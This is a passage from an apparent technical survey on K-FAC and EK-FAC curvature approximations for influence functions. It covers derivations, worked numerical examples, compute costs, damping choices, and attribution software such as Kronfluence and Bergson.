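The evidence is strong for the networks he tested, but it has limits. He tuned every method for training loss and did not study generalisation in depth. K-FAC also did slightly better overall than FOOF on autoencoders, the kind of problem on which Martens and Grosse had introduced it. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) gives some theoretical support to the other side. It proves that K-FAC converges to a global minimum in sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, and that it matches exact natural gradient descent after a particular transformation of the inputs. The theorem still seems compatible with Benzing's account, because the convergence rate depends on the second moments of the inputs, which $A$ contains.

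Benzing measured training loss, not the distance between matrices, so these results don't show that $A \otimes S$ is far from the exact block. They do mean that K-FAC's record as an optimizer isn't evidence that influence scores computed with it are accurate. In training, a distorted step does limited harm because the next step starts from a fresh gradient. Wang and colleagues note that with noisy gradients it often makes more sense to take more steps than to compute each one precisely. An influence score isn't corrected by later steps, so any error in the inverse directly affects the ranking of training examples.

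Factored damping, which made K-FAC a good optimizer, is also the wrong choice for attribution. The PBRF corresponds to $G + \lambda I$, but factored damping adds two further terms. Damping in the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, as described earlier, avoids them. Code borrowed from an optimizer may still damp the factors separately.

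## EK-FAC: the same eigenvectors with measured eigenvalues

K-FAC applies its damped inverse by rotating a gradient into the eigenbasis of $A \otimes S$, dividing each coordinate by the corresponding eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotating back. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces its eigenvalues with averages measured on the data. This method is called the eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker factorization, or EK-FAC. *Purifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues, 2025) credits Liu and colleagues with proposing the same correction, also in 2018.

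### Why K-FAC's eigenvalues are products

Let the columns of $Q_A$ be the unit-length, mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of $A$, and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_A$ hold the matching eigenvalues. Define $Q_S$ and $\Lambda_S$ in the same way for $S$. Because Kronecker products multiply factor by factor,

$$A \otimes S = (Q_A \otimes Q_S)(\Lambda_A \otimes \Lambda_S)(Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top.$$

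The columns of $Q_A \otimes Q_S$ form the Kronecker eigenbasis. Each column is the Kronecker product $u_i \otimes w_j$ of an eigenvector $u_i$ of $A$ and an eigenvector $w_j$ of $S$. Reshaped to match the weight matrix, it is $w_j u_i^\top$. Adding this matrix to the weights moves the pre-activations along $w_j$, in proportion to the input's component along $u_i$. K-FAC gives this direction the curvature $\lambda^A_i \lambda^S_j$.

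The layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million of these directions, but K-FAC computes all their curvatures from only 20,480 factor eigenvalues, so the curvatures can't vary independently. If K-FAC treats one direction as flat, for instance, then $\lambda^A_i$ or $\lambda^S_j$ must be zero, and every other direction that shares the eigenvector with the zero eigenvalue becomes flat too. The exact block $G_\ell$ need not have this pattern.

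George and colleagues compare K-FAC with simpler optimizers such as Adam, which track the mean squared gradient of each weight separately. These optimizers measure the scale of the gradients accurately, but along the coordinate axes, which may be far from the eigenvectors of the curvature. K-FAC probably uses better axes but doesn't measure the scale along them. George and colleagues plotted the correlations between the gradients of 250 weights in a small digit classifier. Rotating the gradients into the Kronecker eigenbasis made the correlations far weaker, which suggests that a diagonal approximation loses much less in that basis.

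### Measuring the curvature along each direction

Let $g = a \otimes \delta$ be the layer's pseudo-gradient on one example. EK-FAC sets the eigenvalue for each direction to the mean squared size of $g$ along it:

$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big((u_i \otimes w_j)^\top g\big)^2\big] = (u_i \otimes w_j)^\top G_\ell\, (u_i \otimes w_j).$$

The second equality holds because $G_\ell = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. So $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the exact curvature of the block along that direction, apart from sampling error when one estimates the average from finite data. The approximate block becomes

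$$G_\ell \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\, \Lambda\, (Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is now a diagonal matrix whose entries are free to take any non-negative values.

If the layer acts once per example, the coordinate of $g$ along $u_i \otimes w_j$ is $(u_i^\top a)(w_j^\top \delta)$, and the two methods differ only in where they take the average:

$$\text{K-FAC: } \mathbb{E}\big[(u_i^\top a)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w_j^\top \delta)^2\big], \qquad \text{EK-FAC: } \mathbb{E}\big[(u_i^\top a)^2 (w_j^\top \delta)^2\big].$$

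The difference is the covariance between the two squared terms. K-FAC's factorisation discards all such covariances, and EK-FAC restores the ones that affect the curvature along individual basis directions.

K-FAC's eigenvalue products can even fall outside the range of the true eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has one weight, with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ on half the examples and $a = 0$ and $\delta = \pm 1$ on the other half. The gradient $a\delta$ is always zero, so the curvature is zero, but K-FAC computes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. EK-FAC's eigenvalues can't fall outside the range because they measure the curvature along unit vectors, which always lies between the curvature matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Eschenhagen and colleagues use this fact to bound the step sizes of a related optimizer.

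The diagonal $\Lambda$ has one entry per weight, so it takes no more memory than the weights, as *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) points out. Estimating it requires another pass over the data, because the eigenvectors must be computed first. After that, a damped iHVP takes the same work as in K-FAC, with $\Lambda_{ij} + \lambda$ as the divisor instead of $\lambda^A_i\lambda^S_j + \lambda$. The corrected eigenvalues no longer factor into an input part and an output part, but *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the matrix square root is still easy to compute. It keeps the same eigenvectors and takes the square root of each eigenvalue.

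Two details of the original implementation matter for reuse. First, all of George and colleagues' experiments approximated the empirical Fisher, which uses true labels. Their derivation works for either true or sampled labels, but the link to $G$ requires sampled ones, which recent attribution work such as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) specifies. Second, they also tested a variant that squares the average gradient of each batch instead of averaging the squares of individual gradients. Independent pseudo-gradients have mean zero, so with batches of 500 this gives values 500 times too small. An optimizer can compensate for a constant factor through its learning rate and damping, but in an influence score with a fixed $\lambda$, the factor would change how strongly the damping acts on each direction.

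### The best diagonal in a given basis

George and colleagues prove that, for fixed eigenvectors, the measured eigenvalues minimize the approximation's distance from $G_\ell$ in the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The proof is short. Let $Q = Q_A \otimes Q_S$, and let $D$ be any diagonal matrix. Rotating a matrix by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so we can compare the two matrices in the Kronecker eigenbasis:

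$$\|G_\ell - QDQ^\top\|_F^2 = \|Q^\top G_\ell Q - D\|_F^2 = \sum_k \big((Q^\top G_\ell Q)_{kk} - D_{kk}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \neq l} (Q^\top G_\ell Q)_{kl}^2.$$

The second sum doesn't contain $D$. The first is zero if $D_{kk} = (Q^\top G_\ell Q)_{kk}$ for every $k$, and those entries are the mean squared gradients that EK-FAC measures. K-FAC's products form another diagonal matrix in the same basis, so they can't do better:

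$$\|G_\ell - G_{\text{EK-FAC}}\|_F \le \|G_\ell - G_{\text{K-FAC}}\|_F.$$

The decomposition also shows that K-FAC's squared error exceeds EK-FAC's by the sum of the squared differences between their eigenvalues. The two methods coincide when K-FAC's eigenvalue products equal the measured eigenvalues. EK-FAC is exact if and only if $Q^\top G_\ell Q$ is diagonal, which means that the Kronecker eigenbasis consists of eigenvectors of the block.

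This theorem suits attribution better than training. Eschenhagen and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors change during training, so the optimal diagonal would require projecting all earlier gradients onto the newest eigenvectors. Optimizers instead use a running average over different bases. In attribution the weights are fixed, so one can compute the eigenvectors first and then measure every gradient in the same basis.

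### A layer with four weights

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs. With probability 0.6, $a = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = \pm(2, 0)$. With probability 0.4, $a = (0, 1)$ and $\delta = \pm(0, 1)$. Both signs are equally likely, so the pseudo-gradients average to zero, as they should. The factors are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

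Both are diagonal, so the Kronecker eigenbasis has one direction for each weight.

| Direction | Weight | K-FAC | EK-FAC and exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First input to first output | 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| 2 | First input to second output | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | Second input to first output | 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96 | 0 |
| 4 | Second input to second output | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

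The true curvature along directions 2 and 3 is zero because no example has both an active first input and a gradient at the second output, or both an active second input and a gradient at the first output. K-FAC spreads the same total curvature, 2.8, over all four directions. No other pair of factors could reproduce the true values either, because if the products for directions 2 and 3 are zero, the product for direction 1 or direction 4 must also be zero. K-FAC's error in Frobenius norm is 1.40, or 58% of the norm of the exact block, while EK-FAC's error is zero.

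Influence scores depend on the damped inverse of the curvature. An example's self-influence, the score it gets when it is also the query, is $v^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} v$, where $v$ is its gradient. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an example with a unit gradient along direction 2 has a self-influence of $1/0.1 = 10$ under the true curvature, but $1/0.34 \approx 2.94$ under K-FAC. The first kind of example has a gradient of size 2 along direction 1, so its self-influence is $4/2.5 = 1.6$ under the true curvature and $4/1.54 \approx 2.60$ under K-FAC.

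A gradient along direction 2 is unlike any gradient in this training set, so the data doesn't constrain the model in that direction. The gradient's exact score is therefore more than six times that of the familiar example, but K-FAC gives the two nearly equal scores.

### What the correction did for training

George and colleagues trained an eight-layer autoencoder on MNIST and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. On the autoencoder, EK-FAC reduced the training loss faster per pass over the data than K-FAC, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. In elapsed time, the version that estimated its eigenvalues from individual gradients was about as fast as K-FAC, while the version that used a running average of squared batch gradients was faster. EK-FAC reached the same validation loss as K-FAC, so it sped up training without improving generalisation.

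On the photographs, EK-FAC outperformed K-FAC with ResNet-34 at different batch sizes, both per pass and in elapsed time. With VGG11, EK-FAC had an advantage at batches of 500 images, but K-FAC with batches of 200 caught up in elapsed time.

At least part of the gain arises only during training, when the weights keep changing. Decomposing $A$ and $S$ at every update would take too long, so K-FAC's eigenvalues go out of date. EK-FAC can update its eigenvalues with every batch and recompute the eigenvectors only occasionally. George and colleagues tested this by computing the eigenvectors for one autoencoder layer at the start of training and keeping them fixed. K-FAC's eigenvalues soon drifted away from those of the empirical Fisher, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer.

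Eschenhagen and colleagues found a similar benefit in Shampoo, another optimizer that uses Kronecker products. Shampoo had relied on rescaling each layer's step to the length of Adam's step, but correcting the eigenvalues made this workaround unnecessary. On a medical scan reconstruction task, the corrected version reached its target in about 2,500 updates instead of 4,300.

For attribution the weights are fixed, so nothing goes out of date, and the only benefit that carries over from training is the correction of the product form. We can't tell from the training results how much that correction helps. Hong and colleagues measured it directly on small networks and found that mismatched eigenvalues usually caused the largest share of K-FAC's error, as a later section describes.

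### Closer to the curvature does not mean closer to the inverse

The optimality theorem is about approximating $G_\ell$, but an influence score uses $(G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}$. George and colleagues state in a footnote that a better approximation of the matrix doesn't guarantee a better natural gradient step, and Eschenhagen and colleagues give the same warning for inverses and inverse square roots.

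The Frobenius norm measures absolute error, so changing an eigenvalue from 10 to 10.09 adds as much to it as changing one from 0.01 to 0.1. But the first change reduces the eigenvalue's reciprocal by less than 1%, while the second reduces it tenfold. The norm is therefore least informative about the flat directions, which carry the most weight in an undamped score.

Suppose that, in the Kronecker eigenbasis, the exact block for two directions is

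$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best diagonal is $(1, 1)$, so EK-FAC replaces this block with the identity. The block's true eigenvalues are 1.99, along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and 0.01, along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. For $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the exact value of $v^\top G^{-1} v$ is 100, while the identity gives 1. Damping narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the two values are 9.1 and 0.91, and with $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.99 and 0.5.

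For a gradient along a single basis direction, the exact self-influence is always at least as large as EK-FAC's, because the reciprocal is a convex function. In this example, the exact value along the first axis is about 50 and EK-FAC's is 1. For a gradient that combines several basis directions, EK-FAC's value can be too large or too small. Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the exact value is 0.50 and EK-FAC's is 1.

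The correction can make a particular score worse. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. On 10% of examples, $a = (3, 3)$ and the mean squared pseudo-gradient is 1. On the other 90%, $a = (1, -1)$ and the mean squared pseudo-gradient is 0.01. Then $A$ is 1.8 times the identity and $S = 0.109$. With the coordinate axes as eigenvectors, K-FAC's eigenvalues are both 0.196 and EK-FAC's are both 0.909. The undamped self-influence of a unit gradient is as follows.

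| Gradient | Exact | EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.56 | 1.10 | 5.10 |
| $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ | 55.6 | 1.10 | 5.10 |

EK-FAC has a smaller Frobenius error than K-FAC (1.26 against 1.61) and is much more accurate for the first gradient. K-FAC is more accurate for the second gradient, although both are far off. K-FAC underestimates the curvature along the axes, which happens to offset some of the error from using the wrong directions.

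### The directions stay where K-FAC put them

A layer with two inputs and one output can produce the two-by-two block with entries of 1 and 0.99. This happens if half the examples have $a = (1, 1)$ and a mean squared pseudo-gradient of 1.99, and the other half have $a = (1, -1)$ and a mean squared pseudo-gradient of 0.01. Then $A$ is the identity and $S = 1$. K-FAC's eigenvalues already equal the measured curvature along the axes, so EK-FAC's correction changes nothing.

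In this example, $A$ is the identity, so any pair of perpendicular directions can serve as its eigenvectors, and choosing $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ would make EK-FAC exact. But if the second input were 1% larger on every example, $A$'s eigenvalues would differ and its eigenvectors would have to lie along the axes. EK-FAC takes its eigenvectors from $A$, which contains no gradients, and $S$, which contains no inputs, so they can't reflect which inputs occur with large gradients. As Hong and colleagues put it, EK-FAC rescales the coordinates but doesn't rotate them, so it leaves out any coupling between coordinates.

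EK-FAC can therefore severely distort rankings. Under the exact curvature without damping, an average pseudo-gradient from either half of this layer's examples has a self-influence of 2. The first half has larger gradients, but the curvature in their direction is larger by the same factor. EK-FAC gives scores of 3.98 and 0.02, so examples that should tie differ by a factor of about 200.

EK-FAC's two scores still have the correct average, 2. Undamped EK-FAC scores on a layer's own pseudo-gradients always have the correct average if $G_\ell$ is invertible, because dividing each mean squared coordinate by itself gives 1 per direction, and the exact inverse gives the same total. K-FAC does not guarantee this. The correction therefore gets the overall level of self-influence within a layer right, even where it distributes that influence wrongly among the examples.

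Correcting the directions requires different eigenvectors, and most of the work on this comes from optimization. *Towards Efficient Optimizer Design for LLM via Structured Fisher Approximation* (2025) describes a two-stage fit. The first stage finds the eigenvectors assuming that the eigenvalues are products, and the second keeps those eigenvectors and finds the best unrestricted diagonal. EK-FAC's correction corresponds to the second stage. The procedure does not then check whether other eigenvectors would suit the new diagonal better. *DyKAF* (2025) instead works on the factors, arguing that more accurate ones should give a basis in which the Fisher matrix is closer to diagonal. KL-Shampoo, discussed in *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), fits the factors using a criterion based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the Frobenius norm.

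Better factors can give only a limited improvement, because every eigenvector they produce still has the form $u_i \otimes w_j$, and a block's true eigenvectors may be linear combinations of several such products. EK-FAC also corrects each block separately, so the entries linking different layers remain zero.

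## Computing influence scores, and the software that does it

An optimizer has to track the curvature throughout training, but attribution needs it only at the final weights. One can therefore fit the curvature estimate once, on as much data as the budget allows, and reuse it for every query.

Decomposing the factors of a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs takes on the order of $M^3 + P^3$ operations. This is a lot of computation if it recurs throughout training, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* calls it inconsequential for attribution, because all queries share the result. The same is true of EK-FAC's second pass over the data, and the accuracy it adds matters more for attribution than for training.

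### The calculation, stage by stage

The paper's procedure has five stages. The first three happen once per model, the fourth once per query, and the fifth once per training sequence.

1. Run the model on a sample of training text, draw a label at each position from the model's predictions, and backpropagate. In every layer, average $aa^\top$ to get $A$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ to get $S$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both factors and store them as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$.
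3. Go through the data again with sampled labels. Rotate each sequence's pseudo-gradient $V$ into the Kronecker eigenbasis, $Q_S^\top V Q_A$, and average the squares of its entries. The result is $\Lambda$, arranged here as a matrix with the shape of the layer's weights.
4. Compute the gradient $V$ of the query's loss, which for a language model is minus the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Rotate it, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotate it back:

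$$V' = Q_S \left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda}\right] Q_A^\top.$$

5. Compute the gradient of each candidate training sequence with its true labels. Multiply it entry by entry with $V'$ and add up the products over all entries and layers. The sum is the influence score.

Anyone who implements this from the paper should check the transposes. The paper's formula rotates the gradient as $Q_S V Q_A^\top$, which is correct if the eigenvectors are the rows of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, but its eigendecomposition puts them in the columns. Code that mixes the two conventions rotates gradients the wrong way without raising an error.

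For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, the eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the measured eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A query gradient of $(1, 0)$ has coordinates $(0.71, 0.71)$ in the eigenbasis. Dividing these by the eigenvalues plus $\lambda$, which are 2.0 and 0.2, gives $(0.35, 3.54)$, and rotating back gives $(2.75, -2.25)$. A training gradient of $(1, 1)$ then scores 0.5 and one of $(1, -1)$ scores 5, although both have a plain dot product of 1 with the query gradient.

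The last stage is a sum over layers, and a sequence's gradient is a sum over tokens, so each score can be split into one number per layer and token. A token's share of the score differs from the effect of deleting the token, because its activations contain information from earlier tokens and its gradient contains information from later ones. Each share also appears one position before the token being predicted. In "President George Washington", the contribution from predicting "George" appears at "President". The paper found the shares useful for locating the influential part of a sequence, but got little insight from the sign of a particular token's share.

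Token scores also helped to screen the results. Sequences whose influence came mostly from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query, so the paper marks a sequence as spurious if the Euclidean norm of its token scores is more than two thirds of the sum of their absolute values. If $n$ tokens share the influence equally, this ratio is $1/\sqrt n$, so the rule mostly catches sequences where one or two tokens dominate. Because of this screening, a published list of top sequences may differ from the raw ranking. The paper leaves open whether the spurious sequences come from errors in the algorithm or from real influence.

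### Where the computation goes

This example uses the same layer as before, with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, and sequences of 512 tokens, as in the paper. If we fit the curvature on 100,000 sequences and search 10 million, the multiplications for this layer are roughly as follows.

| Stage | How often | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate $A$ and $S$ | Once per model | $2.1 \times 10^{16}$ |
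| Eigendecompose them | Once per model | $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ |
| Fit $\Lambda$ | Once per model | $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Compute and rescale a query gradient | Once per query | $2.9 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Compute the training gradients | Once per search | $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Take the dot products | Once per query | $6.7 \times 10^{14}$ |

For a single query, the training gradients account for about 96% of the total. The iHVP, the bottleneck with iterative solvers, is now one of the smallest items. In the paper's timing comparison on ten queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit EK-FAC.

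The figure for $\Lambda$ assumes that the code rotates each token's $a$ and $\delta$ before summing their outer products. These rotations take about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications per sequence, compared with $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ for rotating the finished gradient. Rotating the finished gradient takes fewer multiplications once sequences exceed about 4,800 tokens.

Rescaling a gradient in this layer takes about 27 times as much computation as obtaining it from a training sequence, so applying the inverse to the training gradients instead of the query gradients would take far more computation.

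Searching the whole pretraining corpus would require a gradient for every sequence. The paper estimates that this would cost as much as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive implementation would recompute the gradients for every query. The paper describes two ways to reduce the cost.

One is to filter the candidates with TF-IDF, a standard text-search score, and compute gradients only for the 10,000 best matches. Each query token that also occurs in a candidate document adds

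$$\log\left(\frac{C - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

to the document's score, where $C$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n$ is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million documents, a token found in half of them adds 0.7, while a token found in only 100 adds 9.2. The filter reduces the gradient computation by a factor of 1,000 compared with a search of 10 million sequences. But it can hide the cases in which a model generalises between texts that share an idea and few words. If two queries have different top sequences, the difference may also come from the filter and not from the influence scores.

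The alternative is to search unfiltered data for many queries at once. Training gradients don't depend on the query, so one pass over the data can serve every query. In the example above, scoring 100 queries adds about 6.5% to the computation needed for the training gradients, whereas 100 separate searches would multiply that computation by 100. The paper estimates that for most queries, a random sample of about 5 million sequences contains ten that score at least as high as the filter's top ten. Its searches covered at least 10 million sequences.

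Memory then becomes the limit, because each rescaled query gradient is as large as the weights it covers. For our layer, that is 268 megabytes at four bytes per number. The paper compresses the gradient to a matrix of rank 32, stored as two thin matrices with 655,360 numbers in total, about a hundredth of the original. Before rescaling, a gradient's rank is at most the number of tokens in the query, so queries of up to 32 tokens would compress without loss. Rescaling can raise the rank, because EK-FAC divides each entry by a different number. In tests on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores from rank-32 gradients correlated almost perfectly with scores from uncompressed gradients, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory.

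EK-FAC also has to store the curvature. For our layer, the two eigenvector matrices and $\Lambda$ together contain 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. A further block-diagonal approximation within each layer reduces this storage for the paper's largest models.

### Kronfluence

Kronfluence is a PyTorch package that implements the 2023 paper's method for computing influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC. According to PyPI's *Kronfluence* page, it covers two kinds of module, `nn.Linear` (an ordinary weight matrix) and `nn.Conv2d` (a convolution on images). Its scores therefore leave out parameters in other modules, such as embedding tables.

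The user supplies a trained model, the datasets and a task object, and passes the model and task to a class called `Analyzer`. The command `fit_all_factors` runs the first three stages and stores the resulting factors under a name, so the user can score new queries later without fitting the curvature again. The command `compute_pairwise_scores` runs the last two stages and produces a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example.

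The sample code on the page trains on MNIST images but also loads the training images as the query set. It would compare each of the 60,000 training images with all 60,000, producing 3.6 billion scores, or 14 gigabytes at four bytes each. Setting `train=False` for the queries fixes this by loading the 10,000 test images instead, which would need a sixth of the space.

Ecosyste.ms' *Kronfluence* page lists two supported ways to use several GPUs for larger models. Distributed Data Parallel gives each GPU a full copy of the model and different examples to process, while Fully Sharded Data Parallel splits the weights across the GPUs. Kronfluence also supports mixed precision and gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass.

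The documentation gives Llama-3-8B as an example of a large model the software can handle and suggests another package, LogIX, for bigger models or many queries. One likely reason is memory. The MLP layers of Llama-3-8B contain 96 weight matrices, each connecting 4,096 units with 14,336. At four bytes per number, EK-FAC's eigenvectors and eigenvalues for these matrices take up about 108 gigabytes, nearly five times as much as the weights themselves.

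DepScope's *kronfluence* page lists version 1.0.1 as the latest release and July 17, 2024 as the date of the last update. Safety CLI's *Kronfluence* changelog for that version mentions that reciprocals are computed more precisely and that an error was fixed in how an example computes factors on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The fix changed all of that example's results, so scores from older copies of its code may be wrong.

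### Bergson and the smaller packages

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is a library from the research group EleutherAI that covers more methods and larger datasets. Its command `bergson ekfac` runs the whole EK-FAC pipeline. According to Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* guide, `bergson hessian` with the options `--method kfac` and `--ev_correction` fits only the curvature. Leaving out `--ev_correction` gives plain K-FAC, and other values of `--method` select either a related approximation (TK-FAC or Shampoo) or the second moment of the gradients.

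Bergson offers two ways to handle training gradients. `bergson score` streams the training data past a fixed set of queries and keeps only the scores, much like the shared search described above. It needs little storage and no compression, but new queries require another pass over the data. `bergson build` writes the gradients to disk instead, and `bergson query` searches them for each new query. The 2023 paper rejected disk storage because loading full gradients is slower than recomputing them. In our example, the gradients of one layer for 10 million sequences would take 1.3 petabytes even at two bytes per number. Compressing each one to 1,024 numbers reduces this to about 20 gigabytes, which makes a reusable store practical. Even with compression, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRIF*, reading the stored gradients takes most of the query time when the training set is large.

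The library can also compute per-token scores and split the work across several machines. It supports LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition (an adapter) to each weight matrix. Computing gradients only for the adapters gives gradients with orders of magnitude fewer entries. The scores then cover only what fine-tuning changed in the adapters, so they cannot be used to trace a behaviour back to pretraining.

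Influence scores can also be computed for behaviours that have no natural loss function. The user samples several responses to a prompt, has another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and computes a reinforcement-learning loss from the grades. The gradient of that loss replaces the query gradient. Quirke and colleagues report that filtering training data by these scores reduced emergent misalignment at least as well as filtering with a leading classifier for harmful data. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that results from narrow fine-tuning.

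They advise users to choose whichever method comes closest to differentiating through the whole training run within their budget, so EK-FAC is not their first recommendation. Their own accuracy comparison, described in a later section, supports this advice. Methods that come closer to differentiating through training need intermediate checkpoints, which developers of open-weight models often don't publish. EK-FAC is among the more suitable choices when only the final weights are available or when there are many queries.

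The other packages have narrower uses. According to Quirke and colleagues, dattri offers EK-FAC alongside LiSSA, conjugate gradients, TRAK and many other attribution methods. Its benchmarks cover images, audio and text, and their largest model is the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so dattri suits comparisons between methods on small models.

curvlinops represents curvature matrices as operators that one can multiply by a vector without storing the matrix. curvlinops computes the eigenvalue correction for layers that a network applies repeatedly, and chooses between two ways of doing so according to how much memory they need. It also includes an inverse based on conjugate gradients, an iterative solver. One can therefore use it to compare an EK-FAC result with a solver's answer on the same small model. curvlinops requires a positive-definite matrix for that solver, so a Gauss-Newton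 matrix with zero eigenvalues needs damping first.

The smallest package is *Simple Influence*, from pomonam, the GitHub account that hosts Kronfluence. pomonam describes it as a lightweight library for trying out attribution methods. It contains EK-FAC influence functions, simple baselines such as gradient similarity, and SOURCE, which divides the training run into segments to account for unfinished or multi-stage training. Adapting the library to a new model typically means writing one subclass. Kronfluence's developers had planned to add SOURCE to Kronfluence, but its last release doesn't include it.

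### Choosing λ

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) notes that the details of existing K-FAC packages are often undocumented. Two programs described as computing EK-FAC influence can therefore rank the same training data differently, and differences in damping are a likely reason.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue:

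$$\lambda_\ell = 0.1 \times \text{mean}(\Lambda_\ell).$$

Under this rule, a completely flat direction counts 11 times as much as a direction with average curvature, because their divisors are 0.1 and 1.1 times the mean eigenvalue. But the mean can be far from the typical eigenvalue. Suppose 1% of the directions have an eigenvalue of 100 and the rest have 0.01. The few steep directions then determine $\lambda$, which is about 0.1. This is ten times the eigenvalue of each of the other directions, so $\lambda$ makes up most of their divisor. Without damping, these flatter directions would count 10,000 times as much as the steep ones, and with it they count about 900 times as much.

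When $\lambda_\ell$ differs between layers, the scores correspond to a PBRF that penalises changes in some layers more than in others. A PBRF compared with these scores therefore has to use the same per-layer penalties, rather than a single penalty for all layers.

A relative rule has the advantage of adapting to the scale of the loss. KFAC-JAX's *Standard API* documentation advises users of a fixed damping value to rescale it whenever they rescale the loss. This is easy to overlook in language models, where some programs sum the loss over tokens and others average it. K-FAC requires the sum, because otherwise the squared pseudo-gradients no longer match the Gauss-Newton matrix. If a program averages over 512 tokens, the pseudo-gradients become 512 times smaller and the eigenvalues about 262,000 times smaller. Under the relative rule, $\lambda$ shrinks by the same factor as the eigenvalues,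 so the ranking doesn't change. With a fixed $\lambda$, the damping could outweigh the curvature and reduce the score to a plain dot product of gradients.

Comparisons with iterative solvers have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues warn that stopping a solver early adds unwanted implicit damping. In LiSSA, the weight of a direction after $j$ steps can't exceed $\alpha(j+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, that limit is about 10. This is the correct weight for a flat direction when $\lambda = 0.1$, but when $\lambda = 0.001$ the correct weight is 1,000. EK-FAC and LiSSA can therefore disagree at the same nominal $\lambda$ only because the solver hasn't finished.

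The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the purpose. Approximating a given PBRF requires the $\lambda$ in its definition. To predict the effects of retraining, one could compare several values by their LDS, which is feasible for small models. For a model too large to retrain, a sensible minimum is to raise and lower $\lambda$ tenfold and see whether the top-ranked examples stay the same.

Some programs might replace damping with a thresholded pseudo-inverse, which divides by each eigenvalue above a threshold and sets the other coordinates to zero. For a flat direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01, damping with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a large weight of about 9, whereas a pseudo-inverse with a threshold of 0.1 gives zero. The difference could matter most for rare facts. A fact that appears in only a few training sequences adds little to the average curvature, so its direction can fall below the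 threshold. The pseudo-inverse would then discard the part of the gradient that links a query about the fact to those sequences.

### Other settings that change the ranking

Stages 1 and 3 need labels sampled from the model, and stage 5 needs the true labels. Using true labels throughout replaces $G$ with the empirical Fisher, to which the examples the model has learned best contribute almost nothing. Bergson's implementation of TrackStar deliberately uses the empirical Fisher instead of $G$. Sampling labels introduces randomness, so fits with different random seeds give slightly different scores.

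Numerical precision matters most where a program adds up many small terms. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so $256 + 1$ rounds to 256 and a running sum of ones stops growing there. A sum of $aa^\top$ over millions of tokens would have the same problem, which a 32-bit running sum largely avoids. Rounding can also turn a tiny eigenvalue of $A$ or $S$ slightly negative. EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues are averages of squares and can't become negative, a small advantage over K-FAC's products of eigenvalues. Quirke and colleagues mention lowering the precision of the gradients to save resources, but say that the effect on accuracy is not well characterised.

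Some pipelines divide every gradient by its length before taking the dot product, which keeps examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the results. In the two-input example above, training gradients of $(10, 10)$ and $(1, -1)$ both score 5, but after normalisation they score 0.35 and 3.5. Influence functions include the length because a larger gradient means that removing the example moves the weights further. Normalised scores may still be better at finding relevant examples, but they no longer estimate the effect of removal. Bergson's gradient collector can also rescale gradients using statistics from the Adam or Adafactor optimizers, which changes the relative weight of the parameters and therefore the ranking.

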